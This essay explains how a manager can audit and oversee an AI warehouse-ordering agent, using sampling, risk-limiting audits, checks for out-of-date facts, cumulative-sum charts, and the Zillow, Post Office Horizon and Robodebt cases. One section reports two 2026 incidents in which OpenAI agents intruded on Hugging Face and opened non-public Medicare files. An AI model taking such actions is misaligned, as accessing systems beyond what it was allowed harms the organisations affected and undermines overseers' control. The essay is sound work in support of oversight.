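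The estimate for small orders is very uncertain because each order in the sample represents many others. Finding one error in 72 sampled orders is consistent with anywhere from one to about 108 wrong small orders in total, and a second error would have raised the overall estimate from 33 to 53. The manager knows the exact number of wrong large orders, provided her check catches every error.

That may be worthwhile, since errors in large orders cost more. If an error costs £100 on average in a small order, £800 in a medium one and £3,000 in a large one, the estimated losses for the three groups are £2,000, £8,000 and £9,000. A standard formula gives the most precise estimate of the total loss by dividing the checks in proportion to the number of orders in each group multiplied by the standard deviation of the loss per order. With these figures, she would check all 30 large orders, about 101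 medium ones and 37 small ones.

She should still check some of the small orders. Many small errors can add up, and if she checked no small orders, she would also miss any large orders that an agent had split into small ones.

### Election audits as a worked-out model

Election officials use risk-limiting audits, a form of random checking with a fixed rule for when to stop. People read randomly chosen paper ballots by hand to test the winner that the machines reported, and continue until the evidence for that winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. In *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count if the reported outcome is wrong. Fifteen US states authorised or required such audits when Stark (2022) published *ALPHA*, a newer method.

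Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, describe an audit that needs nothing from the machines except the reported result. This kind is called ballot polling. For a reported result of 55% to 45% and a 5% risk limit, it works like this:

1. Start a running score T at 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. If it is for the reported winner, multiply T by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1. If it is for the loser, multiply T by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.
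3. Stop and confirm the result once T reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Otherwise draw again, or count every ballot.

If the election was a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so T doesn't grow on average. If the reported winner actually lost, T tends to shrink. By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditors can therefore check T after every ballot without exceeding the 5% risk.

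If the reported count is right, the logarithm of T rises by an average of 0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9, or about 0.005 per ballot. It has to reach ln 20, about 3.0, so the audit needs about 600 ballots on average. *DiffSum* (2015) approximates this average as 2 ln(1/α)/m², where α is the risk limit and m is the margin as a fraction, which gives 599. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020) reports averages of 562 to 572 in simulated contests of 20,000 ballots, with samples capped at 2,000.

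The number of ballots an audit needs to check depends far more on the margin than on the size of the election. With a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark expect an audit to check 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%. About 97 would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where voters cast 13.7 million ballots and he received 61.1% of the vote.

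BRAVO works less well when the reported winner is correct but the reported shares are wrong. *ClipAudit* (2017) gives the example of a candidate who reportedly won 70% to 30% but really won 60% to 40%. The multipliers are 1.4 and 0.6, so the logarithm of T falls slightly on average with each ballot (0.6 ln 1.4 + 0.4 ln 0.6 ≈ −0.002). The audit would probably end in a full count of all 50,000 ballots, even though the reported winner really won by 20 points. Stark's method avoids much of this extra counting by updating the expected share from the ballots already drawn.

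If the machines can export their reading of each ballot, auditors can compare it with the paper ballot and so check fewer ballots. For a 10-point margin and a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's rule lets the audit stop after 48 ballots without a discrepancy, a tenth of what ballot polling needs on average. The machines' readings must be final before the sample is drawn, for the same reason that the warehouse manager saves a copy of her table.

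All of this depends on a trustworthy paper record. Voters mark the ballots themselves, so the paper doesn't repeat the machine's mistakes. Officials also have to show that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. Without convincing evidence of that, Lindeman and Stark write, the audit "might be mere theater". If a machine prints the ballot and the voter doesn't check it, the paper may repeat the machine's error, and *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* explains that auditing such printouts can't limit the risk of a wrong result. A stock audit that relied on delivery notes printed by the agent would fail for the same reason.

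The manager can use the stopping rule in the warehouse because lines can be checked against the goods themselves. Suppose she will renew the agent's authority only if fewer than 2% of lines are wrong, and she hopes the true figure is about 0.5%. The clerk picks lines at random and counts the goods for each, one line at a time. Each correct line multiplies T by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. If 2% or more of the lines are wrong, T has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

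If the clerk finds no errors, she can stop after 198 lines. Each wrong line adds about 91 more, and if 0.5% of lines are wrong, she will need about 370 on average. A fixed sample would need only 149 correct lines to rule out a 2% error rate with the same confidence, but the manager would have to choose that number in advance and accept the result. The 5% limit would no longer hold if anyone kept extending the fixed sample until it looked good.

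She also needs to decide what happens if T never reaches 20. Election officials in that case count every ballot. A full stock count would take 333 hours, so she might instead set a limit of 1,000 lines and let the agent's authority lapse if the clerk checks that many without T reaching 20.

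## Noticing when an accurate record has gone out of date

Suppose the clerk's count goes well and the manager renews the agent's authority at the end of January. The count checked the table only as it was in January. By June, pickers have taken boxes without scanning them, suppliers have changed their cartons, and the warehouse has new customers. An accurate record or forecast can go out of date in three ways, and each shows up first in a different place.

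| What changes | In the warehouse | Where it shows first |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | A supplier starts packing gloves 10 to a carton, and the table still has 12 | A count of the next delivery |
| The mix of cases | A building firm becomes a big customer, and made-to-measure shelving goes from 5% of orders to 30% | The order log |
| The relation between a sign and an outcome | Website enquiries used to predict sales three weeks later; now people enquire and then buy from a new rival | Forecasts compared with actual sales |

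A change in the mix of orders can raise the agent's overall error rate even if it handles each type of order as well as before. If it gets 1% of ordinary orders and 10% of shelving orders wrong, its error rate rises from 1.45% to 3.7% when shelving goes from 5% to 30% of orders. Anyone checking the order log would see the shift within days, before they had counted enough mistakes to notice the higher error rate.

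### How soon to recheck a fact

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, a September paper on knowledge that agents store and reuse, give a formula for how quickly a checked fact becomes doubtful. Suppose a fact changes at rate a per day and changes back at rate b. If q is the chance that the record is wrong, it grows by a(1 − q) a day as correct records go wrong, and shrinks by bq as facts return to their recorded values. The two balance when q = a/(a + b). Starting from a check that found the record correct, the chance that it is wrong after t days is

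a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t)).

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.002, a fact changes after 100 days on average and takes another 500 to change back. The chance that the record is wrong is about 25% after 30 days and eventually levels off at 83%. It passes 5% after about five days, so a manager who wants to keep it below 5% has to recheck the fact about every five days.

| Recorded fact | a | b | Long-run chance that it is wrong | Days until 5% |
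|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aisle where gloves are | 0.01 | 0.002 | 83% | 5 |
| The number of gloves in a carton | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 91% | 51 |
| "The supplier has gloves in stock" | 0.01 | 0.2 | 4.8% | Never |

The supplier runs out of stock as often as the gloves change aisles, but it restocks within five days on average. The chance that the record of its stock is wrong therefore stays below 5%, however old the record gets. The manager may still want to call the supplier before promising a customer 400 boxes.

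She can estimate the rates from repeated counts. If the clerk finds 300 lines correct, counts them again 30 days later and finds 12 wrong, a is about 0.0014 per day. With so few errors this estimate is rough, but it gives a recheck interval of about 38 days. Quantities rarely return to exactly the recorded number, so b is close to zero for them.

The formula assumes that the rates stay constant, which they won't during a stocktake or a Christmas rush. Decisions that rest on several facts also become doubtful sooner. If a reorder depends on three independent facts, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 14%.

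### Records that nobody uses

Using a record often checks it without extra work. If a picker goes to the glove shelf every day, the record has had only a day to go wrong, and the chance of an error is about 1% at the rates in the first row of the table. If nobody has been to a shelf for 180 days, the chance is about 74%. The record looks the same in both cases, so the agent may see no sign of trouble until a customer wants the product.

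Free checks help only if someone records what they find, which the picker who found no safety goggles on the shelf did not do.

A wrong record can also keep an agent from seeing the evidence that would correct it. For example, an agent that has stopped using a supplier gets no deliveries that could show the supplier has improved. Wu and colleagues' system therefore keeps comparing suspended records with anything the agent happens to observe. When they turned off that comparison, the agent's success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

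### Choosing what to check

Rechecking all 20,000 lines every five days would mean counting 4,000 a day, which would take about 67 hours at one minute per line, so the manager has to choose which lines to check. Wu and colleagues value a check by what it could change. If the agent is using a record, a check could prevent a loss, so its value is the chance q that the record is wrong multiplied by the loss from relying on it. If the agent has stopped using the record, the value is the chance 1 − q that it is right multiplied by the gain from using it again. The value of the check is the smaller of these two products.

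Suppose relying on an outdated supplier price costs £200, and ignoring a price that is still valid costs £50. If q is the probability that the price is outdated, a check is worth £10 when q is 5%, £40 when q is 20% and £5 when q is 90%. At 90%, the agent should simply stop relying on the price. The method then multiplies the value of the check by how often the agent uses the record and how long the answer will stay useful, and divides by the cost of the check.

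Wu and colleagues tested this in a scripted world of sites and paths, mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The agent started with 26 stored items, all correct. Without rechecking, it succeeded at 85.8% of steps that relied on an item that was still correct and 6.3% of steps that relied on an item that had changed. The table shows each policy's success rate over all steps where checking could matter, with checks limited to 12 of every 100 actions.

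| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% |
| Random checks | 60.8% |
| Checks at fixed intervals | 61.4% |
| Checking any doubtful item at once | 61.9% |
| Checking by value | 71.9% |
| Removing every outdated item, using the true answers | 53.8% |

The last policy used information that no real system has, but it did little better than making no checks, because removing an outdated fact doesn't supply the current one. Knowing how fast things change also mattered a great deal. In a second simulated world, a schedule based on assumed rates scored 68.3% at first and 46.7% once the real rates had moved away from them.

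These results probably overstate the method's benefit, since the simulated facts changed in the way the formula assumes. Its advantage also nearly disappears on the steps where the agent used stored knowledge, where checking by value scored 57.8% and checking doubtful items at once scored 56.0%.

The method in *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, June 2026) needs no rates or costs. It adds up four numbers for each fact: its importance to the task, how directly the next action depends on it, the time since its last check, and the agent's reported uncertainty about it. The agent checks the fact with the highest total if that total is high enough and the agent has checks left.

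They tested the method with GPT-4o mini, an older model, in three artificial worlds. In one, where the agent used tools that depended on one another, the agent ended with 43.1% of its facts correct, compared with 31.3% for an agent that checked at regular intervals. In the other two, which involved moving objects and changing routes, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. Using only the first two numbers, importance and dependence, raised accuracy in the tool world to 49.1%. But every check takes a step that the agent could have used for its task, and a more accurate record did not always mean more completed tasks. Leaving out only the agent's reported uncertainty raised accuracy to 48.8% but cut the share of completed tasks from 20.5% to 8.2%.

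The tool world's results are hard to interpret because, by the study's own measure, none of the method's checks there corrected a wrong fact. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations in their scoring. Their argument against relying on an agent's doubts alone is stronger than their data because it follows from logic. An agent that checks only what it is unsure of will never check an error it is confident about.

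### Whether models recognise outdated memories

Sometimes the agent already has the evidence that a record is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether models would recognise such evidence. In one example, a user tells an assistant that he cycles to work, and months later mentions that he has broken his leg, but never says that he has stopped cycling. The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios with the help of language models, had experts edit them, and placed each pair of remarks in a long conversation history.

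Each scenario came with three questions. One asked directly whether the old fact still held. Another assumed that it did, as in a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third mentioned neither remark but could be answered well only by using the new fact, as in a request for a commuting plan.

| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Must apply the new fact unprompted | Overall |
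|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with the researchers' memory system | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The first two columns show that Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified the fact as out of date when asked, but usually answered as if it were current when the question assumed it. Models released since may score higher, but the risk is worth guarding against. If the manager asks, "Since we have 48 boxes of gloves, can we promise 40 to the hospital?", her question assumes the old figure. She would do better to ask how many boxes there are and when somebody last counted them.

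Chao and colleagues tested LightMem, an existing memory system, on the questions that assumed the old fact. It found the new evidence for 77.5% of them, but still answered 99.0% of that group wrongly. When new information arrives, the researchers' own system immediately decides whether each related memory still holds, needs replacing or has become uncertain. This greatly improved the answers, although the system applied the new fact unprompted in only slightly more than a third of cases.

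All 400 scenarios contain a change, so the scores don't measure how often a system would discard a memory that was still accurate. A system that treated every old memory as outdated might do well on the test and be useless in practice. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in his boot. This counts as evidence that he no longer lives there, but he could be on holiday.

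*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. It also points out that an old memory can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the memory as expired. In the warehouse, a column with the date of each line's last count would be an easy way to mark old figures.

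### When the inputs look normal

Suppose 1,000 enquiries a month used to bring a warehouse 200 sales. After a rival opens nearby, the warehouse still gets 1,000 enquiries a month, from the same towns and for the same products, but only 120 sales. The agent keeps ordering stock for 200. Rechecking the facts won't reveal that the relation between enquiries and sales has changed, because every recorded enquiry really happened. Input monitoring, which compares the data going into a model with the data it received in the past, won't reveal it either, because the enquiries look the same as before.

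Conversely, the monitor may raise an alarm when the building firm arrives, even if the agent handles the new orders perfectly well. Input monitoring is still useful because it gives early warning of a change in the mix, whereas the sales that would show a bad forecast come three weeks later. But the manager has to compare forecasts with outcomes to find a change in the relation.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple change of this kind with grid puzzles in which an agent had to open a locked door in 40 successive rounds. The blue key worked for the first 20 rounds and the green key for the rest, with no announcement. The agent could learn of the switch only by trying the blue key and failing. The EvoBelief system stores each rule with the evidence for it, retires a rule when attempts contradict it, and relies on a replacement only after separate tests have supported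 it. In three versions of the puzzle, the system, using Claude Haiku 4.5, solved 62%, 78% and 83% of rounds before the switch, and 95%, 82% and 78% after it.

In the puzzle, the right key always works, so a single failure is strong evidence that the record is out of date. Sales and counting errors vary from week to week even when nothing underlying has changed, and the researchers acknowledge that such settings would need statistical tests.

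### Adding up small excesses

Suppose the clerk counts 200 randomly chosen lines every week and usually finds two wrong. The manager wants to know if the usual number rises to six. One week with five or more errors is weak evidence of a rise, since it would happen by chance about once in 19 weeks even if the usual number were still two. Several such weeks close together are much stronger evidence. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines the evidence from successive weeks.

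Each week she subtracts 3.64 from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. The 3.64 comes from (6 − 2) / ln(6/2). It is the count that would be equally likely if the usual rate were two errors a week or six, so a higher count is evidence for six rather than two.

| Week | Errors | Errors − 3.64 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.64 | 0 |
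| 2 | 1 | −2.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | +2.36 | 2.36 |
| 5 | 5 | +1.36 | 3.72 |
| 6 | 8 | +4.36 | 8.08 |

If she has set the limit at 5, the chart gives an alarm in week six. The floor at zero prevents good weeks from hiding later bad ones. Without it, 20 weeks with two errors each would take the total to about −33, and it would then take 14 weeks with six errors each to get back to zero.

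A limit of 3 would have raised the alarm a week earlier but also caused more false alarms. The averages below are calculated by modelling the weekly counts with a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for rare, independent events.

| Alarm rule | Average weeks to detect a jump to six | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Running total above 3 | About 2 | About 3 years |
| Running total above 5 | About 3 | More than 20 years |
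| Eight or more errors in one week | About 4 | About 17 years |

For one warehouse, the lower limit seems a good choice. A company with ten warehouses would get about three false alarms a year with a limit of 3, and one every two or three years with a limit of 5. The right limit depends on how much an investigation costs and how much damage another week of errors would do. The running total continues for as long as the warehouse operates, so it will eventually cross any limit by chance. This differs from an election audit, where the score has only a fixed chance of ever doing so.

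The chart works best for the size of change it was designed to detect. If the usual number rose only from two to three, the total would keep falling back to zero, because three is still less than 3.64. A second chart that subtracts 2.47 would detect that smaller rise better. An alarm also doesn't show what caused the rise, which may be a new clerk who counts more carefully than the last one.

The manager can use the same method for forecasts by adding up how far they exceed actual sales. But the manager can't start until the sales are known, and by then the agent may have made many more decisions based on the same mistake.

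### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, lost hundreds of millions of dollars on Zillow Offers, a business it started in 2018 to buy, renovate and resell houses. The price it could offer for a house depended on what the house would sell for months later.

The company learns within days when an offer is too low, because the owner refuses it, but an offer that is too high looks like a success until the company tries to resell the house. The company will also tend to buy the houses it has overvalued, since owners are most likely to accept those offers.

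Zillow seems to have had the quick kind of evidence first. Investors who later sued the company allege that it missed its buying targets in June 2021 because its algorithms had underestimated how fast prices were rising, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. Michigan Public (2021) reported that over the next three months Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, which is more than three purchases for every sale that could test its prices. Limited capacity for renovation and resale also delayed some sales, and the evidence they would provide, until the following quarter.

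In October the company paused its buying, blaming a shortage of labour. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the company had been overpaying for homes, and that by 1 November it was offering about 7,000 of them to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The next day the company announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff.

In its quarterly results, Zillow (2021) reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home it had bought that quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them. Noticing the error did not stop the losses at once. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but had not yet bought.

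How much the model was to blame is disputed. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found prices too hard to forecast six months or more ahead and that the business needed too much capital.

The investors put more of the blame on management. According to the court order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), they alleged that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster, and that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's prices by as much as 7% under this project. The homes offered to institutional investors were worth $400,000 on average, and 7% of that is $28,000, close to the average write-down. But 7% was the alleged maximum, and we can't tell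 how much of the loss came from these increases without knowing how many offers the managers raised and by how much.

The courts have not settled what caused the losses. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025) reports that an appeals court let the investors continue suing as a group in September 2025. That ruling concerned only who may sue together. In a brief asking the Supreme Court to take the case, Zillow (2026) disputes the investors' account of the evidence.

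Separating the two explanations would require the model's original price, the final offer and the eventual sale price for each house. The warehouse manager can keep an equivalent record by logging the quantity the agent proposes, any change she makes and the number of boxes that later sell. If shelves fill with unsold gloves, she can find out whether the agent ordered too many or she did.

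## Getting warnings heard and putting the record right

The people a record concerns are often the first to know that it is wrong. They might be a customer whose gloves never came or a picker who finds the shelf empty. Whether anyone corrects the record depends on whom they can tell and what happens to them when they do.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office spent two decades rejecting such warnings about Horizon, an accounting system that did not use AI. It began installing Horizon in about September 1999, in branches that postmasters ran under contract. A public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, had discovered before then that faults in the software could make the accounts show losses or gains that had never occurred (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025, vol. 1). Williams is satisfied that a number of Post Office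 employees, some senior, also knew or should have known. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

If Horizon shows that a branch should hold £10,000 and the postmaster counts £8,000, the other £2,000 may have gone missing or may never have existed. Recounting the cash can't show which. To find out, somebody has to compare the branch's transactions with the known faults in the software. Fujitsu and the Post Office were best placed to do that, since both had people who knew of the faults. Instead, the Post Office told postmasters that the losses were real and that they were liable for them. In criminal cases, it used Horizon data as evidence of losses and argued that only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain them.

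Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the Horizon system. The Justice Gap's *‘Profoundly disturbing’ human impact of Horizon IT scandal laid bare* describes Martin Griffiths, whose branch in Ellesmere Port had no accounting trouble for years until shortfalls appeared in 2009. His family said he called the helpdesk repeatedly and came away feeling he was the only person with the problem. Many other postmasters had the same experience.

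A rare fault will look like an isolated problem to each person it affects. Suppose there are 10,000 branches and a software fault produces a false shortfall at one in 500 of them each year. The 20 postmasters affected have probably never met, so only someone who collects all the complaints can see the pattern. If people also steal from ten branches that year, two-thirds of the 30 shortfalls are false, even though the software has treated 99.8% of branches correctly. The Post Office can therefore learn very little from a good overall record about whether a particular shortfall is real.

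Williams has kept the detailed evidence on who knew what for later volumes, so the inquiry has not yet fully explained why the Post Office defended the system. The first volume describes two ways a false shortfall could gain supporting evidence. Suspended postmasters who got their branches back had usually accepted liability for the shortfall. Those charged with both theft and false accounting would have heard from their lawyers that admitting false accounting would probably keep them out of prison. Someone reading the files later could easily take the resulting repayments and guilty pleas as proof that money had been missing, though this is an inference and not one of the inquiry's findings.

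The inquiry estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. The Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters, some of whom went bankrupt. Families attribute 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. Williams could not make a definite finding about the cause of those deaths, but regards the link as a real possibility.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1999 | The rollout begins, and complaints follow almost at once |
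| 2000 | The Post Office starts prosecuting people on Horizon data |
| 2003 | Alan Bates, a postmaster, begins his campaign |
| 2009 | Postmasters form the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance |
| 2013 | The Post Office's Horizon prosecutions in England and Wales end |
| 2019 | The High Court accepts the main claims of about 555 people |
| 2020 | Courts quash the first convictions |
| 2024 | Parliament passes an Act to quash convictions in bulk |
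| 2025 | The inquiry publishes its first volume |

Several of these dates come from a journalist's blog, Post Office Scandal, in *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026). The High Court's judgment came about 20 years after the first complaints, and the correction still isn't finished. By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people and settled 87% of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. In July, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that the other five volumes of the inquiry's final report would appear together and were "still some months away". In mid-November the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still had only the first. Police are focusing on 15 suspects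 and will set out their timetable after the final report, Rowe reported for the broadcaster LBC in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

The replacement software that the Post Office introduced in 2010 also produced false shortfalls. Williams began the inquiry assuming that the current version, from 2017, was much more robust, but says that evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters may have weakened that assumption.

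### Robodebt

Unlike the Horizon software, which had faults, the software in Australia's Robodebt scheme worked as its designers intended, but the rule it applied was wrong. A Royal Commission examined the scheme in a 2023 report. The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Their entitlement depended on their fortnightly earnings, but the tax office held their annual income. The scheme divided that income evenly across the year and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

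Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$200 that she earns in the same fortnight. (The rates are invented.) She earns nothing while on the benefit, so she owes nothing. But her income for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 when spread over 26 fortnights. On that figure, her benefit should have been lower by

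0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400 a fortnight,

and over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,200.

Her tax record and the division are both correct. But someone who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same annual income and would owe the full A$5,200. Rechecking the annual figure can't distinguish the two people, so the agency needed to get the woman's payslips or her employer's records before it demanded money.

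### Two incidents from 2026

A problem may come to light quickly if it affects someone who has their own evidence of it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July, so OpenAI identified the source within nine days of its start.

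The other incident took much longer to be reported. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent had opened the files. In the first incident, by contrast, the organisation affected made the intrusion public.

Two cases can't establish a rule, but the difference makes sense because an attack may break something or set off an alarm, whereas reading a file leaves it unchanged. An organisation that waits for complaints will hear little about harm caused by reading files, so it has to search its own logs for it.

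### What a warning needs

The people affected, who at the warehouse include pickers, customers and the suppliers' drivers, need somewhere to report a doubt. Johnson, in *How does your organization know it's wrong — when AI does the knowing?*, proposes a channel that accepts half-formed observations in a person's own words, with no form to fill in and no need to be confident. Johnson also advises against having an AI system summarise the reports, since people would again be relying on its account. One hunch may be noise, but the same kind of hunch from 30 people in different places is worth taking seriously. The different places matter because 30 pickers who discussed the gloves over lunch may amount to one source.

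Whoever answers a report has to check the shelf itself rather than reopen the table. One person also has to read the reports together, as the callers to the Horizon helpdesk needed someone to do.

A channel this open will collect many false alarms. If a check again costs £4 and an error £500, checking every report saves money when more than one in 125 is right. It helps to work out this figure in advance, because by the fortieth false alarm the manager may feel that checking is a waste of money.

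She also needs a record of overrides and their outcomes. Each entry should give the system's figure, the person's figure, the outside evidence and what turned out to be true. The record should include doubts that nobody acted on, because some of those will prove right. Without it, she will mostly remember the objections that wasted her time. The Post Office had material for such a record. The inquiry received evidence of 50 to 60 people who were prosecuted but not convicted, in many cases because the judge directed an acquittal. An acquittal doesn't prove that the software was at fault, but someone who had compared those cases with the postmasters' complaints would have had good reason to investigate the software.

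Somebody must then be able to suspend the system. Postmasters had no power to stop the Post Office using Horizon figures, even when it suspended them over a shortfall. The Post Office also claimed the missing money and, in England and Wales, prosecuted the cases itself, so it had much to lose by accepting the warnings it was judging. The warehouse agent's grant of authority lets the shift supervisor stop its ordering, but this is useful only if her bonus doesn't depend on the number of orders. Where a system's figure creates a debt or an accusation, whoever can suspend the system should also be able to freeze that claim until someone has examined independent evidence, even though this delays claims that turn out to be sound.

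Finally, nobody should suffer for an honest doubt that proves wrong. The Post Office held postmasters liable for shortfalls, so a postmaster who reported one could lose money by doing so. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation for large gaps in experience or authority that hinder communication, sometimes by stopping junior staff from voicing concerns. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, they also warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which people have no real control over the outcome but are there to take the blame. Postmasters using Horizon were in much the same position. As with the personal risk of overruling a machine, staff will have little faith in a promise not to punish doubts until they have seen a colleague be wrong without consequences.

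### Keeping people able to notice

All of this depends on people still being able to tell when something is wrong. Johnson suggests having people handle a random sample of cases, perhaps one in ten, without the AI system's output. This maintains their skill and provides a baseline of independent judgement to compare with the assisted work. The DeepMind researchers similarly suggest that the system occasionally give people tasks it could do itself, because supervisors who never do routine work lose the experience they need when something goes wrong.

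The two proposals differ in how they choose tasks for people to do. If the AI system chooses, it might hand over only easy tasks, and people would get no practice at the cases where they may have to step in. A random draw avoids this, but it will seldom pick a rare kind of case.

The warehouse agent places about 60 orders a week, so a buyer would take six of them. At 20 minutes each, that is two hours a week, or about £2,500 a year at £24 an hour. The buyer may also make more errors than the agent. If she gets 3% of orders wrong and the agent 1%, the 312 orders she handles in a year will contain about six more errors than if the agent had placed them. At £100 per error, the total cost rises to about £3,100 a year. The practice would pay for itself if it enabled her to catch six or seven £500 errors a year that she would otherwise have missed.

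It is not known whether unassisted work would help people catch errors, because neither Johnson nor the DeepMind researchers report a test. A company could run a simple trial by giving some of its buyers unassisted work for a year, giving the others none, and comparing how many planted errors each group caught.

The slice is probably better as practice than as a measurement. The buyer does 78 orders alone in a quarter. If her error rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the expected number of errors would rise from about two to about five, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

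A reader raises a more serious objection in a comment on Johnson's essay. The staff who have useful hunches today learned the work before the tools arrived. Someone hired next year will have read AI output from the first day, and an occasional unassisted case may be too little to build the skill from scratch. If learning to buy stock takes 600 orders, a new buyer who does every order without the agent learns in ten weeks, and one who does only every tenth order that way needs almost two years. New staff might therefore work without the agent for their first few months, then do one case in ten without it. That would cost far more per person and is equally untested.

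### Correcting the record

On day 40, a picker collecting an order for 50 boxes of gloves finds 42 on the shelf, though the table lists 66. A clerk opens the latest delivery and sees that the supplier now packs 10 boxes to a carton. The agent has been multiplying cartons by 12. On day 12, the clerk had counted all 30 of this supplier's products, and every count matched the table.

The manager doesn't yet know how far the fault extends, so she suspends the agent's authority to order, promise or re-count anything that arrives in cartons. She also saves a copy of the table and the log before anyone changes them. The next day the clerk checks deliveries from the other suppliers and finds them correct. The manager then narrows the suspension to the 30 products and has a buyer order those by hand. The wider suspension causes a day's inconvenience, but she starts with it in case the same fault is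 affecting other products.

Putting the record right requires finding the **last verified state**, which is the last time a check capable of finding the error found nothing. On day 26 the manager compared the Friday report with the table, and on day 31 the accounts department matched the supplier's invoices to its delivery notes. Both checks passed, but neither could have exposed the error, because the report came from the table and the supplier bills by the carton. The last verified state is therefore day 12, and everything from day 13 to day 40 is in doubt.

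She shouldn't restore the table from day 12, since that would erase four weeks of genuine deliveries and sales. The clerk recounts the 30 products, which takes half an hour, and enters the new figures, noting the old values and the reason for the change beside them.

The count can also help date the error. There were 40 boxes of gloves on day 12. Six cartons arrived on each of days 15, 23 and 33, and customers bought 190 boxes.

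| First delivery with ten to a carton | Boxes that should be on the shelf |
|---|---|
| Day 15 | 40 + 60 + 60 + 60 − 190 = 30 |
| Day 23 | 40 + 72 + 60 + 60 − 190 = 42 |
| Day 33 | 40 + 72 + 72 + 60 − 190 = 54 |
| None | 40 + 72 + 72 + 72 − 190 = 66 |

The 42 boxes on the shelf are consistent with a change in carton size between day 15 and day 23. If the supplier's packing records confirm this for all 30 products, the manager can drop the decisions made before the first smaller cartons arrived. Until the records confirm it, those decisions stay on the list, because theft or an unscanned sale could have produced the same count.

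Investigations can also extend to systems that came before the one first blamed. The British government has confirmed an independent investigation into the software that post offices used before Horizon. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that a committee of MPs saw signs of problems in one such program, Capture, and feared that there had been more miscarriages of justice than previously thought.

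The manager lists the decisions made since the error and repairs them. She compiles the list from the purchase ledger, the sales orders and the staff files, not from the agent's summary.

| Decisions from day 13 to day 40 | Number | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to customers | 14 | Three can't be met from stock; buy the goods elsewhere |
| Orders placed for the 30 products | 22 | Recalculate the quantities and top up five |
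| Orders that the agent should have placed but didn't | 9 | Place them now |
| Friday reports | 4 | Send a correction to everyone who received them |
| Demand forecasts | 4 | Run them again, leaving out days when the shelf was empty |
| Written warning to a picker over missing gloves | 1 | Withdraw it |

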